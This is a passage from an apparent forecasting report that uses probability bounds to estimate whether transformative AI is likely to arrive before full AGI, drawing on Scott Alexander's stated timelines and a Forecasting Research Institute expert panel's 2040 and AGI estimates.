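This holds because futures that have transformative AI by year t either also have full AGI by then or don't. Futures with both can't be more probable than full AGI by year t, so at least the difference between the two probabilities must belong to futures where transformative AI came first. In the example, the chance of transformative AI by 2042 is 60% and the chance of full AGI is 40%, so transformative AI has at least a 20% chance of coming first. The same reasoning with the terms reversed, applied to 2030, gives full AGI at least a 40% chance of coming first. Someone who knew the probability of every date for each milestone, but not which dates occur together, could conclude only that transformative AI has between a 20% and a 60% chance of coming first.

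In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander expects that in most futures, superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it even odds by 2034. He bases his conclusion on two medians, both counted from the arrival of AGI. He puts the median at ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and at four years for it to be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

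His medians alone don't establish that. He also gives a 25% chance that superhuman AI takes more than ten years, and a 25% chance that adoption takes less than three. If the two delays were independent, his figures would imply a probability between about 44% and 81% that superhuman AI comes first. His conclusion is more plausible if the delays are linked, and he expects adoption to be fastest when a superintelligent AI organises it. But genius-level ability in 90% of fields, perhaps from a different system in each, is less than full AGI.

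The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered two questions to which the inequality can be roughly applied. One was how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave these two levels an average probability of 35%. On the AGI question, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, or about 20% overall. Subtracting this from 35% gives at least a 15% chance that by about 2040 AI will have changed the world as much as agriculture did, without AGI as the panel defined it.

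This calculation mixes an average with medians, so the 15% is approximate. Full AGI is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI in most respects, so its figure would probably be higher. The limit covers only the years to 2040, and the figures are compatible with AGI coming first in most futures. The panel was rating AI's importance to society rather than economic growth. In the same survey, experts still thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was level 8, a "technology of the century" comparable to electricity, which would not count as transformative AI in this report.
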